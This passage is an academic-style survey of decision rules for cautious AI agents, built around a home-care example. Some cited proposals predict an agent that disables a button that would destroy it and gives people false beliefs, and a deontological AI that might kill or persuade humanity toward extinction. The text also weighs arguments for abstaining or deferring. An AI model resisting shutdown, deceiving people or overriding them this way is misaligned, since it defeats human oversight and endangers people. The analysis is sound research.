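Dominitz and Manski trace maximin to the statistician Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Savage, who proposed it in 1951 after criticising Wald's rule as too pessimistic. They find minimax regret appealing because an option's largest regret measures how far the option could fall short of the best choice in any state the evidence allows. This matters when outcome data are missing, since more data of the same kind won't narrow the possibilities. They don't claim that minimax regret is the only reasonable rule, and they say that decision theory gives no grounds for calling any of the main rules more intelligent than the others.

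Dominitz and Manski illustrate the problem with an American election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people approached responded. If nothing is known about the others, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Pollsters report a single figure by assuming that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did, which Dominitz and Manski do not find credible.

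The care company's records have a milder form of this gap. They cover only half of the residents it moved, so the share who did well could be anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent. If "did well" means better than they would have done at home, moving every such resident is worth between -2 and 6 per resident, against 0 for leaving them all. The company would leave everyone at home under maximin, because moving them could be worth as little as -2. It would move everyone under minimax regret, because moving them could turn out at most 2 worse than leaving them, while leaving them could turn out 6 worse than moving them.

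It can reduce its largest regret further by moving only some of the residents. If it moves three-quarters of them, its largest regret is 1.5 per resident, which occurs if the true share is either 25 per cent (three-quarters of 2) or 75 per cent (one-quarter of 6). A maximiser with a single probability has no reason to divide the residents unless the options tie. Choosing at random whom to move would also show the company how similar residents fare in each place. But it would mean treating people differently without any known difference between them, which their families may find hard to accept.

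A modest assumption can make the choice of rule unnecessary. Dominitz and Manski recommend limiting how far the missing people could differ from the others, instead of assuming that they don't differ at all. Suppose the company has grounds to believe that the success rate among the missing residents is within 20 percentage points of the 50 per cent it observed. The overall share is then between 40 and 60 per cent, and moving is worth between 0.4 and 3.6 per resident. Because moving is better than leaving across this whole range, maximin, minimax regret and expected welfare all favour it. An agent with poor data may gain more from a defensible assumption like this than from a better rule of choice.

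### Pessimism about how the world works

A cautious agent can apply maximin to its theories about the world instead of to individual outcomes. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from rewards and considers a set of world-models, each a hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent's actions. The agent calculates the expected reward of every policy under each model, then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest. A single parameter sets how many models it considers, and a larger set makes it more pessimistic.

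Suppose *p* is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 in the agent's three models, so that moving the woman is worth -1.2, 2 or 5.2. The agent would move her if it considered only the middle model, but not if it considered all three. Harsanyi's objection has less force here, because the agent still weighs outcomes by their probabilities within each model. If *p* were above 0.375 in every model, the agent would move her despite the chance of a bad result.

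Like maximin, though, it depends on the baseline. If a missed move again counts as a loss of 10, leaving her is worth -7 under the worst model (*p* = 0.7) and moving her is worth -4.2 under the worst model (*p* = 0.3), so the agent that considers all three models now moves her. Anyone who builds such an agent has to choose the zero point of its rewards carefully.

Pessimism also discourages the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it defer to a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. They prove that, given an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never cause an "unprecedented event", with a high probability that the designers can set. This holds even if nobody can specify in advance which events to worry about. They also prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's,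 while the probability of deferring falls to zero.

The guarantee against unprecedented events fits catastrophes better than ordinary mistakes. Bad transfers to respite homes have happened before, so the agent could cause one without doing anything unprecedented. In an online post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen adds that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting and would be less likely to outperform a human. He is unsure how useful a very pessimistic version would be. In an Oxford thesis, Cohen (2023) later concluded that pessimism is a viable path to safe agents when their uncertainty is well quantified. Uncertainty is hard to quantify well where nobody has recorded how people fared.

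### Rights and prohibitions

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that an AI system check its plans against negative rights, which protect people from outside interference such as killing or theft. They leave out positive rights, which entitle people to things such as education, because they regard the state as the natural provider. The system would predict which of its plans an official adjudicator would rule a violation, and discard those plans before acting. The adjudicator would decide only a small minority of cases itself, and its rulings would serve as the correct answers in training.

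The proposal relies on existing agreement. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite a review of 84 published lists of AI principles, 60 of which included avoiding harm and 47 privacy. A system could also apply these limits without estimating the woman's welfare, though it would have to predict the adjudicator's rulings instead.

A system that discards plans needs a fallback. In the home-care case, it could take a null action that its designers regard as safe, such as leaving the woman at home, or ask someone who can rule on the plan. But limits that protect only negative rights already favour leaving her there. Taking her from her home without her consent looks like interference, while letting her spend the night in a cold flat seems to breach only a positive right to care. Unless someone else can consent for her, the agent will tend to leave her there whatever the value of *p*. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept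 that their constraints are only part of a solution and may need suitable positive goals alongside them.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) defends prohibitions that hold however much good an act might do. Its main argument is that if an AI system wants to do something terrible, its aims have probably gone wrong. Suppose there is one chance in a million that we would really want it to kill a large number of people, and one in a thousand that its aims have gone wrong in a way that leads it to try. If it then decides to kill them, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that its aims have gone wrong, so a ban would almost certainly improve its behaviour. The argument works only for acts that hardly anyone could want, so it gives no reason for an outright ban on moving frail people to respite homes.

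A duty limits what an agent does without distorting what it believes. A designer could try to get the same caution by giving the agent false values, for instance by telling it that a bad move is worth -40 when it believes the true figure is -6. Barrington warns against this kind of fix. A capable system may find evidence against the falsehood and reject it. If the system keeps believing the falsehood, it will draw further conclusions from it, perhaps that it should also avoid taking residents to hospital.

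Absolute prohibitions are hard to apply to risky acts. A rule against causing death must also specify how large a risk of death an AI system may take. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on any such chance would leave the system unable to act. But a fixed risk threshold gives the system no reason to choose the less harmful of two acts that both exceed it.

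Barrington's answer is that the agent should round the expected severity of the duty violations under each option, then use expected value to choose between options that round to the same figure. Suppose a death counts as 1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.01. If the ambulance ride has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing the woman, the expected violation of 0.001 rounds to zero, and the agent chooses according to her welfare. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected violation stays at 0.02, and the agent leaves her at home, provided that leaving her there violates no duty. Because the agent rounds expected severity and not probability, it still prefers a small risk of killing one person to the same risk of killing a billion.

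Small risks add up. If each ride has a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a death, the risk of a single ride rounds to zero, but 100 rides have about a 33 per cent chance of causing at least one death. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent uses up its risk allowance. The agent might then refuse to move the last resident of the year on the same evidence that justified moving the first, which seems unfair to the last.

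The rounding agent also violates a principle that most decision theorists accept. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a 100-chamber revolver with one loaded chamber at Amber. If the loaded chamber is up, firing would kill her but not firing would lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is up, firing would only frighten her. Ronnie should not fire if he knows the chamber is loaded, because of his duty, or if he knows it is empty, because frightening her would be pointless. Savage's sure-thing principle implies that he also should not fire when he doesn't know. But if he rounds the 1 per cent chance of killing her to zero, the many lives at stake make firing the better choice.

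This agent violates the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms behind the coherence theorems, so it cannot be described as maximising the expected value of anything. Barrington argues that such agents would still not behave irrationally, and that they would face no pressure from their surroundings to become maximisers.

### Protecting people's power to pursue their goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace welfare with power, which they define as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Their agent doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. For each goal a person might have, it estimates *C*, the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her power, in bits, is

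log₂ Σ *C*²

where the sum covers all her possible goals and the exponent of 2 is the value that Heitzig and Potham suggest. If she can choose between two results for certain, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit of power. Four goals that she could each attain with a probability of 0.5 give a sum of 1, and so no power at all. The square therefore favours a few reliable options over many doubtful ones.

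The agent combines measures of different people's power in a way that protects whoever has least. When the inequality-aversion parameter is 2, no gain to three people who each have 1 bit of power can make up for taking a fourth person's last bit. This addresses the problem of comparing two residents' gains, but it relies on a choice of axioms, and Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

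Heitzig and Potham predict from simple models that the agent will ask people to confirm their orders, because a person may have made a mistake and an irreversible act removes the chance to change her mind. If people err 10 per cent of the time and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, the agent asks for one confirmation. It usually lets people pause it, unless it expects them to use its off switches too often or they depend heavily on its help. But for most parameter values it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham have left testing the approach in realistic settings for later work.

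The agent needs a model of how people would behave given each goal, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. They showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's planner from her preferences. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing the preferences but still have to assume something about the planner.

A person's welfare can also change when her power does not. The frail woman may be too ill to affect what happens tonight, whatever she wants. The measure treats all possible goals alike, so a night certain to be comfortable and a night certain to be painful seem to score the same, unless they differ in what she will be able to do later. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the agent weights goals by how likely people are to have them. Comfort would then count for more, but the agent would again need to learn what people want.

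### Changing the weight of a moral theory

The proposals above set limits in advance. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) instead lets circumstances adjust how much weight an agent gives to each moral theory. The initial weights reflect people's support for each theory and sum to 1. The agent then gives less weight to a theory that judges acts by their consequences if it can't foresee those consequences well, and less weight to fixed rules if the situation is new. A ban on vehicles in a park, for example, wasn't written with ambulances in mind.

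In one example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Suppose act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, starts with a weight of 0.6, and a rule prescribing rescue starts with 0.4. The robot has too little computing power to predict how many people the insulin would save, so it multiplies the utilitarian weight for the left room by 0.1. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which leaves utilitarianism with about 0.13 and the rule with about 0.87.

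Because the weights can differ from room to room, the robot can reject an option that every theory favours. In another version, the second theory is two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. Only the right room has a rule, so poor foresight reduces the theory's weight only in the left room.

| Theory | Left room: score | Left room: weight | Right room: score | Right room: weight |
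|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories rank the left room higher, but the robot goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that every theory ranks higher should also rank higher overall. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can produce such violations. They don't see this as a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their example, each department at Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because more women had applied to departments that were hard to get into.

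The comparison seems to count against them. In the Berkeley case, the overall figures misled people and the departmental figures corrected the mistake. By analogy, the robot should trust the two theories' separate verdicts, which both favour the left room. Its choice also depends on an arbitrary baseline, as maximin does. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores leaves that theory's preference for the left room exactly as strong, but changes the totals to 1 for the left room and 0 for the right.

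Poor foresight is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make a moral theory less likely to be right, because it is ignorance of the facts. An agent with poor foresight could shrink its doubtful estimates towards a prior, as Smith and Winkler recommend, while keeping the same moral weights for every option.

### When duties recommend disaster

D'Alessandro says that rules against harm can themselves lead to terrible acts. Many deontologists (philosophers who hold that duties don't depend mainly on how good the consequences are) think the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. If harms counted ten times as much as benefits, the agent would move the frail woman only when *p* was above about 0.86, which many people would accept.

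The same asymmetry has much stranger consequences in other cases. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure. If causing pain is a harm, and only vastly greater benefits can justify harm, then having children is wrong unless the good in a typical life vastly outweighs the bad. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill constructed a related "paralysis argument". Everyday acts slightly change when people conceive, and therefore which people will exist and suffer. If causing harm is worse than allowing it, one should do as little as possible. An agent that accepted this argument would leave the woman at home every night and might not even call the nurse.

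D'Alessandro worries that a powerful AI system with such duties might harm humanity rather than merely stand idle. It might expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to help create enormous numbers of new beings. If it had a duty to minimise its own future violations, it might disable or kill humanity now to avoid taking part. It might also persuade a few leaders that humanity should die out. Some other versions of deontology are no safer. On one view, which does not add up harms to different people, an agent forced to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population should toss a weighted coin, which would leave a one in three chance of extinction.

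Deontologists can reply that duties usually concern only the agent's own actions. I must not kill one person to stop someone else from killing five, so an AI system must not kill people to stop them from having children. D'Alessandro grants this, but notes that several philosophers think an agent may commit a smaller wrong to prevent itself from committing greater ones later. A referee questioned whether a system would see itself as responsible for a later version's acts. D'Alessandro answers that it might if the two versions were similar enough, as a person facing brain surgery might feel responsible for what they would do afterwards.

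In reply to the paralysis argument, Charlotte Unruh argues that harming is worse than allowing harm only when the act increases someone's prior risk of harm, and D'Alessandro thinks she is right. Everyday acts that merely change who will exist don't increase anyone's prior risk. The extra caution still applies to the frail woman, because moving her exposes her to new risks.

Designers could also weaken the asymmetry, for instance by counting harms only twice as heavily as benefits. D'Alessandro objects that the theory resembles consequentialism more as the two weights get closer. This matters less to a designer who only wants a cautious agent than to someone defending deontology. He argues that adding strict safety rules on top of the duties might not work either, because the system could then have a duty that the rules forbid it to fulfil.

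How safe duties make an AI system depends largely on whether they are goals for it to achieve or a filter on its plans. In D'Alessandro's most violent scenarios, a system acts to reduce its own future violations. Barrington's agent could become such a system because it maximises the expected fulfilment of its duties, unless its designers make it count only violations that its present act would commit. Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposed filter gives the system no such aim, and would reject a plan to kill people because the plan itself violates the right to life. But it might not reject a plan to persuade people to stop having children, since arguing with someone doesn't ordinarily violate a negative right.

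## The case for holding back when the options cannot be ranked

Maximin and minimax regret produce a decision even when the evidence is poor. An agent could instead accept that its ranking is incomplete, meaning that it ranks neither option above the other and doesn't rank them as equal. This can happen because the agent has only a range of probabilities, or because the options offer goods with no common measure. In either case, the argument goes, an agent that can't tell whether moving the woman is better than leaving her should not move her.

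### A range of probabilities

Suppose the agent's evidence rules out any *p* below 0.2 or above 0.8 but gives no reason to prefer any value in between. Moving the woman is worth anything from -2.8 to 6.8, and leaving her is worth 0, so neither option is better across the whole range. They aren't equally good either, because a slightly nicer room that raised the value of moving by 0.5 at every *p* would still not make moving better across the whole range.

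Philosophers call such a set of values an imprecise probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* traces the long history of such models. An online post, *a note against the maximality rule*, explains that an agent need not assign probabilities to the members of the set, since doing so would produce a single precise probability again. If the agent treated every value as equally likely, for example, it could average them to 0.5, value the move at 2, and go ahead. Another post, *Should you go with your best guess?*, describes this refusal to settle on a value as suspension of judgment, which it distinguishes from merely distrusting exact numbers.

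Asking the nurse may help, depending on how often she is right. The table includes the 1 that asking subtracts.

| What the agent does | Expected welfare at *p* = 0.2 | Expected welfare at *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her | 0 | 0 |
| Moves her | -2.8 | 6.8 |
| Asks a nurse who is always right | 1 | 7 |
| Asks a nurse who is right 80% of the time | -0.36 | 5.16 |
| Asks a nurse who is right 60% of the time | -1.72 | 3.32 |

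If the nurse is always right, asking her is better than moving or leaving at both ends of the range. Expected welfare is linear in *p*, so asking is also better everywhere in between, and the agent should ask even though it can't rank moving against leaving. If the nurse is right 80 per cent of the time, leaving is better than asking at the bottom of the range, and moving is better than asking at the top. Asking is best only when *p* is between about 0.24 and 0.56, so all three options remain unranked.

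### Two rules for sets of probabilities

Under maximality, an option is permissible unless some other option has higher expected welfare at every probability in the set. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) defines an option as E-admissible if, for at least one probability in the set, no other option has higher expected welfare. Every E-admissible option is also permissible under maximality, but not vice versa.

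Maximality and E-admissibility give different results for asking the nurse who is right 60 per cent of the time. Leaving the woman is better than asking this nurse when *p* is below about 0.40, and moving her is better than asking when *p* is above about 0.34. No single alternative is better than asking across the whole range, so maximality permits asking. But at every value of *p* at least one alternative is better, so asking isn't E-admissible.

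E-admissibility excludes an option that is never best, which seems right. In defence of maximality, which can permit such an option, nobody can name the option that the agent should have taken instead. Maximality compares options two at a time, and *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, examines what such comparisons can miss.

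They also discuss a third rule, Γ-maximin, which picks the option whose lowest expected welfare across the set is highest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares this to a game against nature, in which nature chooses the probabilities that are worst for the agent. With no nurse available, Γ-maximin recommends leaving the woman at home, because the lowest expected welfare is 0 if she stays and -2.8 if she moves. But like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it would recommend moving her if a missed move counted as -10. Maximality and E-admissibility don't depend on the baseline in this way, because they compare options at the same probability.

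### Cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman objected to judging acts by their consequences, arguing that people can't foresee most of them. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) describes someone who pauses to help an old lady across the road. The pause slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can change which child they conceive. Everything that child goes on to do is partly a consequence of the pause. Such effects needn't fade over the centuries, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. If *n* independent effects each add or subtract the same amount, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of *n*.

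Greaves answers that these effects make no difference to expected value. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If the agent gives both stories the same probability, they cancel out. This argument relies on the principle of indifference, which Lenman rejects because different ways of dividing up the possibilities yield different probabilities. Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle fails but thinks some restricted version must hold, since otherwise nobody could assign even odds to an unfamiliar coin. Her reply seems right where the two stories are exact mirror images, as in the case where swapping Ada's and Ben's names changed nothing. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between these simple cases and the more difficult ones fails.

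In the difficult cases, which Greaves calls complex, someone has reasons to expect better long-run effects from one act and different reasons to expect better long-run effects from the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Its evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But preventing those deaths also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply. The frail woman's case could be similar on a smaller scale. A stay in the respite home might make it easier for her to accept help later, or it might cause her to lose the habits that let her live alone.

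Greaves suggests representing complex cluelessness by a set of probability functions that disagree about which act is best. She then considers three accounts of what the agent may do. With *p* anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 and no nurse on duty, they have these results:

- The liberal criterion, which is maximality, permits both moving the woman and leaving her.
- The restrictive criterion permits an act only if no other act is better at any probability in the set, so it forbids both.
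- On the supervaluational criterion, an act is definitely permissible if it is best at every probability in the set and definitely impermissible if it is best at none. Here it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible. (Greaves's written definition has "all" in one place where her discussion requires "any".)

Greaves thinks the third account best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. Under the liberal criterion, the agent is like Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good options when it could have picked either without worry. But none of the three accounts favours leaving the woman over moving her. The restrictive criterion, which sounds the most cautious, forbids both leaving her and moving her.

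Greaves also doubts that the problem is as deep as it feels. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people get by with somewhat arbitrary choices. She regards being paralysed by every such decision as something close to a pathology. She leaves open the possibility that a rational agent should settle on one set of probabilities and maximise expected value.

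Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that maximality conflicts with many of the cause rankings made by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. His argument assumes that the indirect effects of an act are both overwhelmingly important and inscrutable. If he is right, maximality leaves open many choices that people thought they had settled.

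### Values without a common measure

Better evidence would narrow a range of probabilities, but the agent might still be unable to rank the options. Suppose the agent knows exactly how each night would go. In the respite home the woman would be warm and well looked after, while at home she would be colder but among her own things and free to do as she liked. A careful judge who knew all this might still think neither night would be better for her.

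The small-improvement test distinguishes options that cannot be ranked from options that are tied. If a night in the respite home and a night at home were equally good, the same stay in the respite home with a slightly better dinner would have to be better than the night at home. If the judge still doesn't think it better, the original options weren't equal, and philosophers call them incommensurable. Welfare scores can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Scoring the move at +10 or -6 against 0 for staying, as in the home-care case, presupposes that somebody has already made the comparison.

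*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) illustrates incommensurability with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. The choice would have been hard even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. A minority of philosophers think that in such cases one option is always better or the two are equal, and that people just can't tell which. On that view, the problem is again missing knowledge.

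Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, calls a choice hard when the options can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. She says such options are "on a par", meaning that each is better in some respects and overall they lie in the same neighbourhood of value. Choosing between medicine and architecture might be like this. She thinks a machine that makes choices for people and shares their values should face hard choices too, and that when it does, it should "halt its processing and await human input" (quoted in Wang).

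Chang's reason for bringing in a human applies only to hard choices. She thinks that, as far as the merits of the options go, it is always permissible to toss a coin between options that are uncertain or that can't be compared at all, but never in a hard choice. Her argument therefore applies if the agent knows how each night would go and still can't rank them, but it doesn't require an agent to consult anyone just because *p* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Even in a hard choice, she proposes that the agent defer, so the woman stays at home only until someone answers.

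The human is supposed to add a commitment. On Chang's account, when the reasons that the world supplies do not settle a choice, a person can create a new reason by committing to one of the options. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) accept much of her account but argue that robots cannot create reasons this way. They also doubt whether designers or users can do it on behalf of a robot that operates autonomously. If the woman could be asked, she might commit to staying at home and so settle what is good for her tonight. It is less clear that a duty nurse can make that commitment for her.

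### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise hard choices because their designers build them to optimise. When an agent has several objectives, designers usually give each one a weight and add up the weighted scores. The software that plans a self-driving car's path, for instance, combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single cost. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives well, and nobody claims that the weights reflect a defensible view about how to distribute risk. Once the weights are fixed, every pair of options is ranked or tied, so the method cannot represent options that cannot be ranked.

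Pareto methods compare options without assigning weights to the objectives. They discard an option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and they keep the rest. Wang cites research on sharing donated livers that compared hundreds of policies on deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, then left policymakers to choose among the policies that remained. But two options can both remain whether they are equally good, incommensurable or far apart in value. Three apples and four oranges would remain alongside one apple and seven oranges, whether a shopper found the two bundles equally good or incommensurable. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would also both remain, because only the second provides cake, even though the first is clearly better.

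A model's uncertainty about its output is also a poor sign that options cannot be ranked. An agent that gives two options a 50 per cent chance each may lack information or may rate them as equal. Wang grants that a language model can describe a choice as hard and explain why, but sees this as predicting what people would say. Training a model to predict this reliably would be difficult, because records of people's choices rarely show whether they preferred an option, picked it arbitrarily or talked themselves into it. Giving respondents an "incommensurable" button would help only if they could distinguish incommensurability from indifference and doubt.

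This matters for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. Experts could all be certain that no exact exchange rate between fairness and efficiency is correct. An agent that gave the two values fixed weights would then not share their judgment, however well its designers had consulted them. Wang also thinks people have reason to distrust a decision maker that never finds anything hard, just as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy.

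As a remedy, Wang suggests an ensemble, a group of models that score the options with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If not, the agent classes the choice as hard. Say the respite home scores 8 for comfort and 2 for familiarity, while the woman's flat scores 3 and 8. A model that weights the two equally scores the respite home at 5 and the flat at 5.5. A model that gives comfort a weight of 0.6 scores them at 5.6 and 5. The two models rank the options differently, and still do if better heating raises the respite home's comfort score to 8.5, so the choice passes the small-improvement test.

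Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it. It would certainly detect disagreement among the models, but whether that disagreement amounts to incommensurability depends on how the designers chose the weights. If they had used weights of 0.55 and 0.6 for comfort, both models would have favoured the respite home and the choice would have been easy. The ensemble also works in much the same way if the designers think one set of weights is correct but don't know which. Wang insists that this uncertainty is different from incommensurability, but the designers would have to tell the agent which one it faced.

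Wang also criticises Chang's proposal. Chang doesn't specify what kind of AI she means, so she overlooks that a language model can already label a choice as hard. She also doesn't show why machines must recognise hard choices at all, when people have long used ordinary software to make decisions without that ability. And she defines hard choices in terms of reasons for action, which, in Wang's view, no existing machine responds to. Wang adds that tossing a coin is sometimes fine, for example when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

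Human review has practical limits too. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous, and Wang thinks the same is probably true of trading, military uses and some healthcare. Most of this objection does not apply to the home-care case, because the agent makes one decision an evening and a nurse is on duty. Wang agrees that recognising hard choices makes most sense where decisions are neither frequent nor fast.

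Wang thinks an agent that recognised a hard choice could defer to a human, pick at random, or resolve the choice by changing its own objectives, as people sometimes do when they deliberate. No known system can change its objectives in the way people do, and one that could might adopt objectives nobody wants. Wang doesn't list holding back as an option, and in the home-care case it would amount to picking one of the two options.

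### Impossibility theorems about populations

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have complete rankings. He draws on population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others have shown that several principles that seem hard to deny can't all be true of a complete ranking.

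One theorem starts from a small population of very happy people, A. Population B is A with everyone made happier and a large number of people added whose lives are barely worth living. One principle implies that B is no worse than A. Population C is the same size as B, but everyone in it has the same welfare, just above that of the people added in B. A second principle implies that C is at least as good as B if enough people were added. A third implies that raising everyone's welfare in C a little makes it better. But a fourth implies that A, if its members are happy enough, is at least as good as any population with such low welfare. Together, the four principles imply that A is better than itself.

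Eckersley proposes treating the contradiction as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose the agent may class two populations as incomparable instead of ranking them. At least two comparisons in the circle must then be incomparable, because if only one were, the remaining steps would form a chain that ranks those two populations.

In his other version, the rankings are complete but the agent is unsure which is correct. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the *n* principles in the circle, so the agent's probabilities that each one fails must add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities must therefore be 1/*n* or more. With four principles, the agent must give some principle at least a 25 per cent chance of failing.

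These bounds give little support to abstention. The 1/*n* bound constrains an agent's probabilities, but the agent can still choose whichever option it thinks most likely to be best. The bound on incomparable pairs doesn't apply when the agent can rank the two populations it is choosing between. Neither bound favors inaction, since doing nothing also leads to some population, which the agent has to compare with the others. Eckersley notes that decisions based on uncertain rankings will sometimes violate the principles "at least by inaction".

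He lists several things an agent could do when it can't rank its options, including doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but says none is ideal. His most practical suggestion is to take the option most likely to be best if it leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise ask a human. The effect of this deferral rule depends on the margin, which the theorems don't specify.

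One can also escape the contradiction by giving up one of the principles, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so widely about which principle to give up. The worry is reasonable for systems that affect who will exist. The theorem does not apply to the choice of where one woman spends the night, because the same people exist either way. However, Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goods, such as freedom and fairness.

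### Why holding back needs a further reason

If neither moving the woman nor leaving her is better, the agent may do either by the standard of expected welfare. To conclude that it should hold back, a defender has to add a rule, such as keeping the default unless another option is better at every probability in the range. Under that rule, the agent would move her only if the bottom of its range was above 0.375.

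That rule protects whatever arrangement is in place. Suppose the daughter has already booked the respite home and an ambulance is on its way, so the woman will be moved if the agent does nothing. With the same range of 0.2 to 0.8, the rule now lets the move go ahead.

A defender might point out that leaving her at home is often easier to reverse, since the agent can still move her tomorrow. The agent should count this as a benefit of leaving her. If it is worth 3, leaving her is worth 3 and moving her is still worth between -2.8 and 6.8, so the options remain unranked. The ranking was shown to be incomplete because a small improvement to one option did not settle it, and a modest benefit from reversibility does not settle it either. Reversibility would have to be worth more than 6.8 for leaving her to be better across the whole range.

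Waiting is easier to justify when it brings information. Suppose a blood test due in an hour would show for certain whether she is better off moved, and the delay lowered the value of the outcome by 1. Waiting for the test would then be better than either moving her or leaving her where she is at every *p* in the range, just as asking the infallible nurse was. But waiting would be justified because it ranks highest, not because the ranking is incomplete.

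A better reply is that interfering with someone requires a moral justification. The usual justification for taking someone from her home without her consent is that she will be better off, and an agent that can't rank the options can't claim that. Leaving her where she is may not need that kind of justification. This argument supports holding back, but it assumes that the difference between acting and not acting matters morally, apart from any effect on welfare.

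### Losses over a sequence of choices

Incomplete rankings may also cause an agent avoidable losses. Suppose two residents may need moving, and the probability of a power cut tonight is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The first has electric heating, so moving her is worth +10 if the power fails and -6 if it doesn't. The second would go to a respite home with no generator, so moving him is worth -6 if the power fails and +10 if it doesn't. Each move on its own has an expected value between -2.8 and 6.8. An agent that holds back whenever it can't rank its options leaves both residents at home, for a total of 0. Moving both would have been worth 4 whether or not the power failed.

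No agent with a single probability for a power cut would leave both at home, since that probability would have to be at most 0.375 and at least 0.625. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets to argue that rational agents must have precise probabilities. Chandler replies that Elga hasn't shown that only precise probabilities satisfy the principle behind his argument. Chandler also argues that a slightly weaker principle is compatible with at least one way of choosing with imprecise probabilities, though not with all of them. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* reports that Seidenfeld favoured E-admissibility over maximin for decisions made in sequence.

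The agent can avoid the loss if it knows about both residents in advance and compares whole plans. Moving both is better than moving neither at every probability, so maximality rules out leaving both at home. If the second case comes up unexpectedly, the agent can apply a rule like the one that protects agents with incomplete rankings from money pumps, and refuse any result worse than one it has already passed up. If it left the first resident at home, it would then move the second.

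This rule requires a record of earlier refusals, so a care agent that handles each resident in a separate session, with no memory of the others, can't apply it. An agent that tossed a coin for each resident would leave both at home a quarter of the time, while one that always held back would leave both at home every time.

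## The case for passing the decision to a human

An agent that can't tell whether to move the woman may be able to ask someone who can tell. If that person usually chooses well, following their answer should lead to a better result than the agent's own best guess, so even a maximiser has a reason to defer. The strength of that reason depends on how much more the person knows and on the drawbacks of asking.

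### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot designed to do what is best for a human but uncertain what that is. The robot can take an action worth *U* to her without giving her a chance to stop it, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. She knows *U* but can't write it down for the robot. If she is rational, she allows the action when *U* is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise.

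Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the expected value of *U*. A robot that decides alone therefore gets max(E[*U*], 0), the larger of that value and 0. If it waits, it gets *U* whenever *U* is positive and 0 whenever *U* is negative, which is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never below *U* and never below 0, its average can't be below either E[*U*] or 0:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

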